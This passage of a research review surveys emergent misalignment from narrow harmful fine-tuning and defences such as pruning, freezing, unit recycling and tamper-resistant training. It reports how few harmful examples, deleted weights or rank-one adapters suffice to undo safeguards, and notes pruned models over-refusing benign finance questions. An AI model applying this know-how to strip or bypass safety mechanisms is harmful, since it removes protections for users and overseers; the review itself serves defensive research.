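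| Condition | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, persona removed throughout | 0.0 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random directions removed throughout | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, persona added at increasing strengths | 0.0 to 45.4 |

This is strong evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on directions that exist before the harmful training. But removing the persona also cut the model's score for giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on from 0.90 to zero, so the intervention may have prevented it from playing any bad character. Also, the random control matched only the number of directions removed, and the persona directions may carry much more of the model's activity than random ones do.

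Nadaf studied a single model, trained with low-rank adapters. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the persona could have come from that stage rather than from pre-training. Removing the persona only after training, while the model was generating answers, worked less well than removing it earlier, reducing misalignment by about a third. Either the trained model had other ways to express the behaviour, or the later intervention was weaker.

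### Weights that change and activations that matter

The weight changes that cause misalignment don't need to point along the persona directions. In another fine-tune, Nadaf blocked the part of each weight update that pointed along those directions, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. In finished models, the part along the persona directions made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. This may be because changes in other directions alter the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights then activate the persona.

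Nadaf also tested whether harmful fine-tunes use idle directions in weight space, which are directions that don't affect the loss, such as changes to the outgoing weights of a dead unit. Nadaf took eight directions shared by the weight changes of three misaligned models and measured how sharply the loss curves along them. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight random directions, and even the flattest was more curved than its random counterpart.

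This counts against the idea that these fine-tunes mostly move weights that do nothing. But the eight weight directions are separate from the persona directions in the activations, and Nadaf did not measure how the two are related. Gradient descent also tends to move weights in directions that affect the loss, so a harmless fine-tune might show the same steepness, but Nadaf did not test this.

### Blocking the usual route

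Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a gentler method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They left the features in place but penalised the model for strengthening them. They chose features that caused misalignment when steered in the original model and reduced it when steered the other way in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they added this penalty to the loss:

λ × average over tokens of [sum over chosen features of max(0, z′ − z)²]

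Here z is a feature's activation in the original model, z′ is its activation in the model during training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.09λ to the penalty, and one that falls adds nothing. For features that weaken in misaligned models, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

The penalty reduced misalignment by up to 95%. At one setting, it cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad data, even though the features came from experiments on financial advice alone. The model still learned the narrow task, though it scored about 4% lower than without the penalty. This suggests a model can learn to give bad advice on one topic without becoming broadly misaligned, which Nadaf's experiment left in doubt.

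With longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had rerouted the behaviour through other features or layers, so the chosen features seem to be the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one. The new route could use other established features or previously silent units. To tell which, researchers would need to record unit activity before training and again after misalignment returns.

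### Why unrelated features rise together

Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that narrow training has broad effects because a model's features overlap. Models seem to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each layer of Qwen2.5-14B has room for only 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model represents more features than that, some must overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. Vetter and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

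The geometry is simple. If training moves an activation a distance t along one feature's direction, its component along another feature's direction rises by

t × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose cos θ is 0.3 and t is 2, so the second component rises by 0.6. If it was 0.5 before and the second feature switches on at 1, that feature is now active, even though nothing in the training data called for it. It was the feature equivalent of a near-threshold unit. Under this account, fine-tuning can wake something silent by accident, without needing it as storage.

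In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report results that fit a shared geometry of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters and found that activations on training prompts and unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions. A model's activations on a test question before the harmful training also predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards, explaining between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. What a model has already learned therefore partly determines which questions it gives misaligned answers to.

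### How far the changes spread

Vetter and colleagues also found that between 7% and 27% of features, depending on the model and layer, had a different average activation after fine-tuning. A small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change. These figures include changes from benign fine-tuning, so they don't measure harm.

The large share of unchanged features also doesn't show that fine-tuning affects only a small part of the model. Vetter and colleagues used 44 prompts and autoencoders with at least 131,000 features, only about 50 to 100 of which are active on a typical token. Many features probably never activated before or after fine-tuning, and these count as unchanged. It would be more useful to measure the share of features that were inactive before fine-tuning and active afterwards, separately for harmful and harmless data.

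Narrow fine-tunes change a model's activations in recognisable ways, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned, with the models they came from. The method averages the difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the difference pointed towards words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model mention investment returns when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

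These fine-tunes left traces in the models' activations on random web text, which should have stayed almost the same if the fine-tunes used only spare capacity. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting and finds that removing them improves the fine-tuned models' performance on unrelated text. Mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. A model can therefore learn a narrow task with less effect on unrelated text, but ordinary narrow training does little to limit that effect.

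A trace of this kind is close to a constant vector added to the activations. Like the vectors Sinii and colleagues trained, it could switch on near-threshold units across many kinds of text, though nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

### One unit's worth of capacity

The spare-room account is less convincing because harmful behaviour apparently needs very little room. Wang and colleagues describe experiments from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) in which a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix caused emergent misalignment.

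With rank one, the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter shrink to two vectors, a and b. The layer then computes

Wx + (a · x)b

The adapter computes one number from the input and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. A plain feed-forward unit does the same, but applies an activation function in between. For a square matrix in a model as wide as Qwen2.5-14B, the adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers, as many as one plain unit has in its incoming and outgoing weights.

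A fine-tune can cause broad misalignment with about as many parameters as a single unit. Dewulf and colleagues counted far more dead units in Rnj-1 than an attacker would need. The adapter also adds its own parameters, so it would work even if no unit were idle. Such a small change can have such a broad effect only if the model already contains most of what the behaviour requires. This fits the reuse account and suggests that a shortage of spare units would not stop an attacker, although spare units might still affect how quickly training works.

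### Why changed weights are a poor guide

Another approach is to count the weights that change during training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training with reinforcement learning or preference methods such as DPO. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This matters for harmful training because Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers.

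Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning were spread evenly over almost all layers and weight matrices, rather than confined to a small, distinct part of the network. The changes to each matrix also had nearly full rank, so they could not be compressed into a small adapter without loss.

Many weights appear unchanged largely because of rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a change to a weight w is visible only if it is larger than about |w|/256. That is about 0.002 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.00002 for a weight of 0.005. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which smaller changes add up. In *SparseRL-Sync*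 (2026), fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed between consecutive updates of the working model, but changes in the more precise copy were not nearly as sparse.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a test designed for this format. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared. Rounding explains only part of the pattern, because the visible changes tended to fall in the same places. They compared one layer's feed-forward weights across five training runs on different data. On average, 58% of the weights that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

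Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to the main structure of each matrix, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. Most harmful fine-tunes are supervised, so this finding modestly supports the reuse account. It doesn't mean that reinforcement learning uses idle units, since active units have many small weights too.

Rounding could make idle units look more involved in fine-tuning than they are. Some nearly unused units have very small weights, as in Sager and colleagues' models, so a tiny change to those weights survives rounding. The same change to a busy unit's larger weights could be rounded away.

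The number of changed weights doesn't measure how much a model has learned. A rank-one adapter for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has only 10,240 trainable numbers, but merging it into the matrix can change all 26 million entries.

### Two conflicting findings about units

Two comparisons mentioned earlier seem to disagree about units: Tanwar and colleagues found little change in which gates are open, while *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* reports a large turnover in the most important units. The two measures differ in almost every respect:

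| | Tanwar and colleagues | *Targeted Neuron Modulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight base, instruction-tuned and medical models | Base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models |
| Text | 100 million tokens of medical articles per model | Small sets of contrasting prompts |
| Measurement for each unit | Whether its gate is open | Difference in average activation between two sets of prompts |
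| Units compared | All units in a layer | The 200 with the largest difference |

If one unit's difference falls from 1.0 to 0.6 after tuning while another's rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the second may replace the first on the list, even though both were active throughout. Conversely, thousands of minor units could become active without reaching the top 200.

The lists also overlap far more than chance would predict. An overlap of 8.5% to 29% means they share 17 to 58 of their 200 units, while two random lists would share about one at most. The true overlap could be higher, because most of these comparisons used only eight prompts of each kind, which makes the rankings noisy. Comparing two lists made from the same model with different prompts would show how much of the turnover is noise.

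The location of the top units barely changed. Before instruction tuning, an average of 84% of them were in the last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B, and afterwards 85% were. Tuning therefore seems to bring in different units from the same layers. A list of top units doesn't show whether the new ones were inactive before tuning or only less important, which is what matters for dormancy.

Tanwar and colleagues also analysed the weight changes directly, and the result fits the reuse account less well. They found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing directions in attention but added new ones to feed-forward layers. So fine-tuning may create some new structure in the layers that contain the units. But a new direction doesn't require a dormant unit, because training can also change the outgoing weights of an active one. Neither comparison involved harmful fine-tuning.

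### From features to units

Evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features doesn't show that it reuses active units. A feature is a direction f in the activations, and each unit in an earlier layer contributes to it by

hᵢ(vᵢ · f)

where hᵢ is the unit's activation and vᵢ is its vector of outgoing weights. Suppose vᵢ · f is 0.4. A silent unit that rises from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.2 to the feature, and so does a busy unit that rises from 2.0 to 2.5. An autoencoder that reads only the combined activations can't distinguish them. Fine-tuning could therefore strengthen an old feature by waking dormant units, by driving active ones harder, or by changing outgoing weights or attention.

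Researchers could separate these with existing models. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released the features they identified in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One could fine-tune that model on bad advice, calculate how much each unit adds to the rise in those features, and sort the units by the dormancy scores and distances from the switching point they had before fine-tuning. A harmless fine-tune on the same topic would serve as a control.

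If most of the rise came from units that had been silent, the spare-room account would still hold for units, even though the features existed before fine-tuning. Under the reuse account, most of the rise would come from units that were already active, or from attention. The units would need testing on jailbreaks and fiction as well as ordinary requests, because otherwise a unit that normally responds to villains could look dormant, as the toxic persona feature nearly did.

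## Does pruning a model before release make harmful fine-tuning harder?

A developer can delete the units that stay silent on test data, or the weights that help the model produce harmful answers. If the spare-room account is right, deleting silent units should make harmful fine-tuning harder, but nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers have tested deleting harm-related weights. This reduces the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples is enough to undo much of the benefit.

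### Deleting silent units

Deleting a silent unit barely changes the model's behaviour on the data used to identify it as silent. Strictly dead units get no gradient while they stay off, so deleting them can slow harmful fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning would have activated them.

Fine-tuning can activate near-threshold units more easily than dormant ones, so deleting near-threshold units might slow an attack more. But these units are also more likely to contribute to the model's performance already, especially in models with smooth activation functions.

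Wild and Anderson held silent units at zero, and Sokar and colleagues deleted such units. In both cases the networks kept learning as well as before, but they did not have to learn a new behaviour.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, came closer to a safety test. They scored the weights of Llama2-7B-chat by their importance to refusals and deleted the least important ones. One of their scores is

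score = |w| × ‖X‖

where w is the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the activation it multiplies, measured on a set of refusals. For a unit's outgoing weights, that activation is the unit's own. If a unit is silent during refusals, its outgoing weights score close to zero and are among the first to go.

The pruned models were slightly more resistant to some jailbreaks. Deleting weights at random made the model less safe and much less accurate. But low-scoring weights also include small weights in active units, and Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune the pruned models, so the result doesn't show whether pruning made harmful fine-tuning harder.

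Their other results suggest that pruning silent units could be risky. Less than 3% of the weights mattered a lot for refusals but little for ordinary tasks, and deleting them raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. A developer who deleted every unit that was silent on ordinary text might delete part of the safeguard, so the data used to identify silent units should include harmful requests.

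A direct test would take fairly little compute. One could delete the dormant units of a public model, check that its predictions and refusals stay the same, and then fine-tune the original and pruned versions on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples.

### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, chose weights by their effect on harmful output. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct:

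1. They disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. They scored every weight by how much it helped to produce those answers.
3. They scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, and protected the most important ones.
4. They set the top-scoring harmful weights to zero, except for those on the protected list.

The score for harmful answers is

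score = average of w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer. A low loss means that the model is likely to give that answer. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 scores −0.01, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were +0.02, deleting the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues therefore kept the sign and deleted only weights with negative scores. For the protected list they ignored the sign, because a weight can matter to ordinary tasks in either direction.

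They deleted about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, about as many as in three to six whole units, though they were scattered across the model.

Harmful output fell sharply under most of the jailbreaks tested. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful output less than deleting the highest-scoring ones did.

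How well pruning works also depends on how the model was trained. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo-3-7B with refusals disabled, allowing scores on trivia questions to fall by at most 10 percentage points. Pruning cut harmfulness by 38.5% in the version trained only on example answers, but by 94.1% after preference training with DPO. Preference training seems to concentrate harmful output in weights that ordinary tasks need less, so pruning probably could not protect a base model released without it.

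### Fine-tuning the pruned models

To test harmless fine-tuning, Orgad and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They then scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for specific and convincing help:

| Model | Harmfulness without pruning | Harmfulness with pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
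| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

This is good evidence that pruning can limit accidental damage to safeguards, at least in the two smaller models. For the largest, the difference was 0.071, which is not much bigger than the standard deviation of 0.042 between runs of the pruned model. Such a small difference is surprising, because in other tests Orgad and colleagues found that harmful and ordinary abilities are easier to separate in larger Qwen models. They used one fixed amount of training, so we don't know whether the pruned models would have caught up with the unpruned ones after more training.

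Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the models on just 30 harmful requests and answers, which largely restored the pruned models' harmful output, though the answers were often less useful. In one test, they also supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and had another model rate how much the rest would help a malicious user. Each of the three unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while the pruned models received more ratings between 1 and 4. For example, when asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the unpruned Llama model gave a full technical specification, but the pruned one only named and described the tool.

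So pruning left a handicap after this small attack. But an attacker can easily collect more than 30 examples, and Orgad and colleagues don't report how many would remove the handicap. They describe their work as a source of insight, not a ready-to-use defence.

### Pruning before narrow bad training

Pruning worked better against emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues used three datasets, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. For each, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer another 1,000 prompts. They used these answers to find the weights that supported the bad behaviour, deleted those weights from the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

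In every case, the pruned models gave fewer misaligned answers outside the topic of their training data. Deleting random weights had no such effect. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour about as well as unpruned models, even on the prompts that had guided the pruning. In most cases, deleting weights chosen with one dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

Nadaf tried and failed to edit the persona directions out of finished models' weights. Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their effect on the output and deleted them before the harmful training, and these differences may matter. But misalignment returned with longer training in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, and Orgad and colleagues don't report a similar test.

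A developer would also need to anticipate the type of harm. Deleting the weights that support answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Pruning also left the narrow behaviour intact, so it may not stop someone who only wants a model to help with a specific crime.

### Were the deleted weights in dormant units?

Orgad and colleagues chose weights for their effect on harmful output, not for inactivity, and they give no figures for how active the corresponding units were. Their score does rule out one possibility. If a unit has activation h, the gradient on its outgoing weight vᵢ is hGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the matching entry of the gradient on the block's output. The weight's score is therefore the average of

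h × vᵢ × Gᵢ

If the unit barely activates throughout the harmful answers, h is close to zero, and so is the score. Probably few of the deleted weights came from deeply dormant units, therefore. Some could have come from near-threshold units, because the gradient on a unit's incoming weights can be large even when its activation is small.

A unit could also be active in harmful answers and inactive on ordinary text, as the toxic persona feature nearly was. The protected list doesn't show whether the deleted weights were in such units. For Llama, it covered only the top 0.07% of weights on ordinary instructions, so a deleted weight could have ranked just below that and still been in regular use. The experiments are compatible with the deleted weights being in dormant units, regularly active units, or both.

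The random control doesn't test the spare-room account either, because it removed a tiny share of weights without regard to activity, which would leave nearly all of a model's idle units in place. Orgad and colleagues have released their code, so somebody could identify the deleted weights and measure their units' dormancy scores on both ordinary text and harmful answers.

### How deleted behaviour comes back

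The simplest explanation for the recovery is that fine-tuning makes the deleted weights nonzero again. The gradient on an outgoing weight, hGᵢ, doesn't depend on the weight's own value, so a weight at zero can start to change on the first training step if the rest of the unit still works. A low-rank adapter can also add to the zeroed weight. Ordinary full fine-tuning can't revive a unit once all its weights are zero, but anyone who has the model's weights can replace those zeros with new values.

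Behaviour can also return somewhere else. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. (These neurons appear to be entries in the output of each layer and not feed-forward units.)

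In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the deletion lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Before the deletion, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but afterwards a layer two steps earlier did.

The neurons that took over tended to have represented something similar before. One neuron had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to both "Maltese" and "Bronze". This pattern fits the reuse account better than the spare-room account. But Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose, and they didn't measure whether dormant neurons also took part.

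The results from DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Deleting the neurons ranked as important lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting random ones lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking may therefore have missed many neurons the model needed. All three models were also small and were retrained on thousands of sentences, whereas Orgad and colleagues used 30 examples.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, observed a similar recovery without deleting anything. GPT-2-small can complete "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". They trained it on sentences with wrong endings, and the damage was mostly to the attention heads that copy the right name. When they retrained it on correct sentences, the original mechanism returned after a few passes through the data.

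Relearning can also strengthen a safeguard. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests, identified the units that contributed most to refusals, and switched them off a few at a time while training the models with DPO. The remaining units learned to produce refusals, and the researchers then switched the original ones back on. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the harmfulness score of an attack that removes safety units from 0.81 to 0.11. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded harmful fine-tuning from their threat model, so it isn't clear whether the extra refusal units would withstand it. An attacker could also use a model's ability to relearn to weaken a safeguard.

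### Freezing the safeguard instead

If safety depends on a small set of weights, another idea is to leave them in place and stop fine-tuning from changing them. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B-chat with examples from Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model no longer refused:

| Share of weights frozen (%) | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
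|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights slowed the loss of refusals when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, but made almost no difference with 50. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Changes in earlier layers may also disable a safeguard by altering its inputs.

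Newer tests gave similar results. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting certain weights in just five of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the twelfth to the sixteenth, can disable its refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) froze the first 18 layers of the same model, which include all five, and trained only the layers above them on harmful examples. The model still lost refusals, although a separate safety classifier flagged fewer of its answers as unsafe. The paper also froze a group of layers recommended in an earlier defence and fully fine-tuned the rest, after which the models refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The earlier defence had been tested on backdoor data or ordinary instructions, which may explain why it had looked more effective.

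*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing more favourably, saying that it maintains baseline safety effectively but limits how well a model can adapt. Freezing may maintain safety under very light fine-tuning. But the examples in Wei and colleagues' test were harmless too, and 50 of them were enough to defeat freezing.

Freezing is an option only for companies that keep the weights private and run the fine-tuning themselves. They can also repair a model after fine-tuning, a step that someone who has downloaded the model can skip. *NLSR* compares a fine-tuned model with a safer reference version and replaces the safety-related weights in the layers that have changed most. Across training sets with 1% to 30% harmful examples, this reduced the average share of harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8%, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

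### What pruning costs

Deleting 0.001% of a model's weights had little effect on most of the general tests that Orgad and colleagues ran. The Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%. The largest losses were in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

The problem was worst on harmless topics that resemble forbidden ones. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of Orgad and colleagues' ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2.3% before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused only 1.4%, but began 73% of its responses with an apology. Pruning also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama labelled harmful from 2% to 32% when it had to answer yes or no.

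Some of the protection may come from this extra caution. It can't all come from refusals, because harmful output also fell when Orgad and colleagues disabled them. With refusals disabled, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text. But a model that refuses most questions about personal finance may not be worth releasing.

Pruning against emergent misalignment had less predictable side effects. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting the weights linked to extreme sports significantly reduced coding ability. Factual knowledge was also much harder to remove selectively. When Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that supported answers to trivia questions, other abilities also declined. This kind of pruning may therefore be too imprecise for a developer who wants to delete dangerous knowledge, and not only the tendency to share it.

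With either kind of pruning, developers won't see losses on text they didn't test. Orgad and colleagues tried harmful requests in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, and the pruned models gave less harmful answers in all of them. But they measured only harmfulness in these languages, so a model that had become worse at Javanese in general could have looked safer.

The same risk is probably greater when a developer deletes units because they are silent. If a language makes up 0.001% of the test text, a sample of 20 million tokens contains only about 200 tokens of it. A unit that handles some of that language's grammar might never fire in the sample, and the developer would then delete it. Adding more web text would help only slowly. A better method would be to test each rare language and specialist subject separately and keep any unit that becomes active on one of them.

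## Would recycling dormant units strengthen or weaken a safeguard, and at what cost?

Recycling a dormant unit carries the same risk as deleting it to the model's performance on rare languages and specialist subjects, because both set the unit's outgoing weights to zero. But a recycled unit can learn from any later training data, including an attacker's, so recycling alone probably makes a safeguard slightly easier to remove.

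### The first training step

Sokar and colleagues point out that recycling a unit doesn't change the network's output if the unit's dormancy score is exactly zero. At a small positive threshold, the output changes slightly. Recycling has a much larger effect on how the unit responds to training.

As before, the gradient is φ(z)G on a unit's outgoing weights v and (G · v)φ′(z)x on its incoming weights, where G is the gradient on the block's output. Suppose that G has length 1, the input x has length 10, and G · v is −1 for units that still have their old outgoing weights. The table gives the size of each gradient on the first step:

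| Unit | Activation | Gradient on outgoing weights | Gradient on incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant ReLU unit at −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant SiLU unit at −8 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Recycled SiLU unit at 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Pruned unit, all weights zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Busy SiLU unit at 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 9.3 |

The gradient on the recycled unit's outgoing weights is about 270 times as large as on the dormant SiLU unit's. The gradient on its incoming weights is zero at first because v is zero. After one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, v is −0.00073G. If G stays about the same, the gradient on the incoming weights is then about 0.007 on the second step, and they start to change too.

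A new low-rank adapter starts in the same state, with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Apart from the activation function, recycling 100 units in a layer is therefore much like releasing the model with an untrained rank-100 adapter already inside it.

A rough calculation suggests how much this might speed up training. Through the outgoing weights, one step of plain gradient descent changes the block's output on the same token by

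−η(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)G

where η is the learning rate and the h's are the activations of the layer's n units. If a share d of the units is silent and recycling makes them as active as the rest, the sum grows by d / (1 − d). In Rnj-1, where Dewulf and colleagues counted 1.1% of units as dead, that is a gain of about 1%. In Wild and Anderson's ReLU model, where about 30% of units were unused, it is 43%. The real gain is probably smaller, because busy units have incoming weights that already pick out something useful, and recycled units have random ones.

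Legitimate users would get the same gain as attackers, since the gradient φ(z)G has the same form whether the data is harmful or not.

### Filling the recycled units before release

A developer could also train the recycled units on ordinary or safety data, so that no unit is idle when the model is released. This is only a proposed defence. The developer would probably have to freeze all the other weights during this training, because otherwise the units already in use could learn most of the new material and the recycled ones very little.

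The proposal assumes that an occupied unit is harder for an attacker to use than an idle one. The last row of the table suggests the opposite, at least for speed, because an occupied unit gets large gradients on both its incoming and outgoing weights. Occupying a unit can hinder an attacker only in that changing the unit damages whatever it was doing.

That damage may not deter an attacker. An attacker wants to damage units that help the model refuse harmful requests, and damaging a unit that does something harmless may reduce quality elsewhere only a little, or not at all. In the *Fine-Pruning* experiments, networks held a backdoor in the same units that handled their normal behaviour.

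Redundancy is a better argument for the proposal. If the recycled units contained a second mechanism for refusing, an attacker would have to disable both. Extra refusal units did make Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models more resistant to the removal of safety units. But fine-tuning can change both mechanisms at the same time, so a second one might not delay the attacker much.

A fair test would need four versions of a model: the original, one with recycled units, one with units that were recycled and then filled, and one with the same extra safety training but no recycling. Without the last version, researchers couldn't tell whether filling the units had helped or whether any extra safety training would have worked as well.

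### Attackers can add their own capacity

Suppose the proposal worked perfectly and every unit in the released model was in use. Anyone with the weights could still add new ones. An adapter of rank r on a matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs has

r × (d₁ + d₂)

trainable parameters. Feed-forward matrices in Llama-3-8B measure 4,096 by 14,336, so a rank-one adapter on one of them adds 18,432 parameters, or 0.03% of the matrix's 58.7 million. As the research on emergent misalignment showed, a rank-one adapter can be enough to corrupt a model broadly. The number of units in a released model therefore doesn't limit what others can teach it, whether the developer has pruned the idle ones or filled them.

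This seems to mean that a defence has to control how the model learns, not how much capacity it has. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied how far such control can go. Their method, SpecDef, makes some weight matrices stretch their inputs much more in a few directions, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. Like recycling, it changes how the model trains without changing its answers, but it slows training.

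It does this by increasing the curvature of the loss. For a single weight w with loss ½Lw², where L is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηL. If η is above 2/L, w grows in magnitude with every step. If a developer raises the curvature in one direction from 1 to 100, the highest stable learning rate falls from 2 to 0.02. Training in every other direction then has to use that lower rate too, which takes about 100 times as many steps.

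Rosati and colleagues prove that SpecDef slows training for people who aren't trying to get around it. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast learning, and that the same attack works against a broad class of similar defences. The attack makes the model larger, but the size grows only linearly. They conclude that slower training can help to prevent accidental misuse but can't provide security against a determined attacker.

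### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to practise against harmful fine-tuning before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an influential version called TAR:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
3. Work out which weight changes would make the copy worse at the harmful task.
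4. Apply those changes to the original model, together with changes that preserve its general abilities.
5. Repeat, up to 750 times.

When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the copy's errors in the third step, the model learned to make errors rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding the copy for uncertain predictions worked throughout the simulated attack.

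On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% without a defence. After 28 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR version scored 31.3% on average, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the best alternative defence scored 57.2%. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%, even before any attack.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the standard model, while the conversation quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR didn't withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes low-rank adapters.

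Newer methods try to make the practice attacks more realistic or reduce the compute they need. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) trains a second network to generate harmful adapters from the model's activations. The method trains the model to stay safe with these adapters attached and trains its general skills with them removed, which should keep the two goals from interfering with each other.

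*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for 1,000 steps of safety training with the loss

½ × (loss on safe answers with weights θ + δ) + ½ × (loss on safe answers with weights θ)

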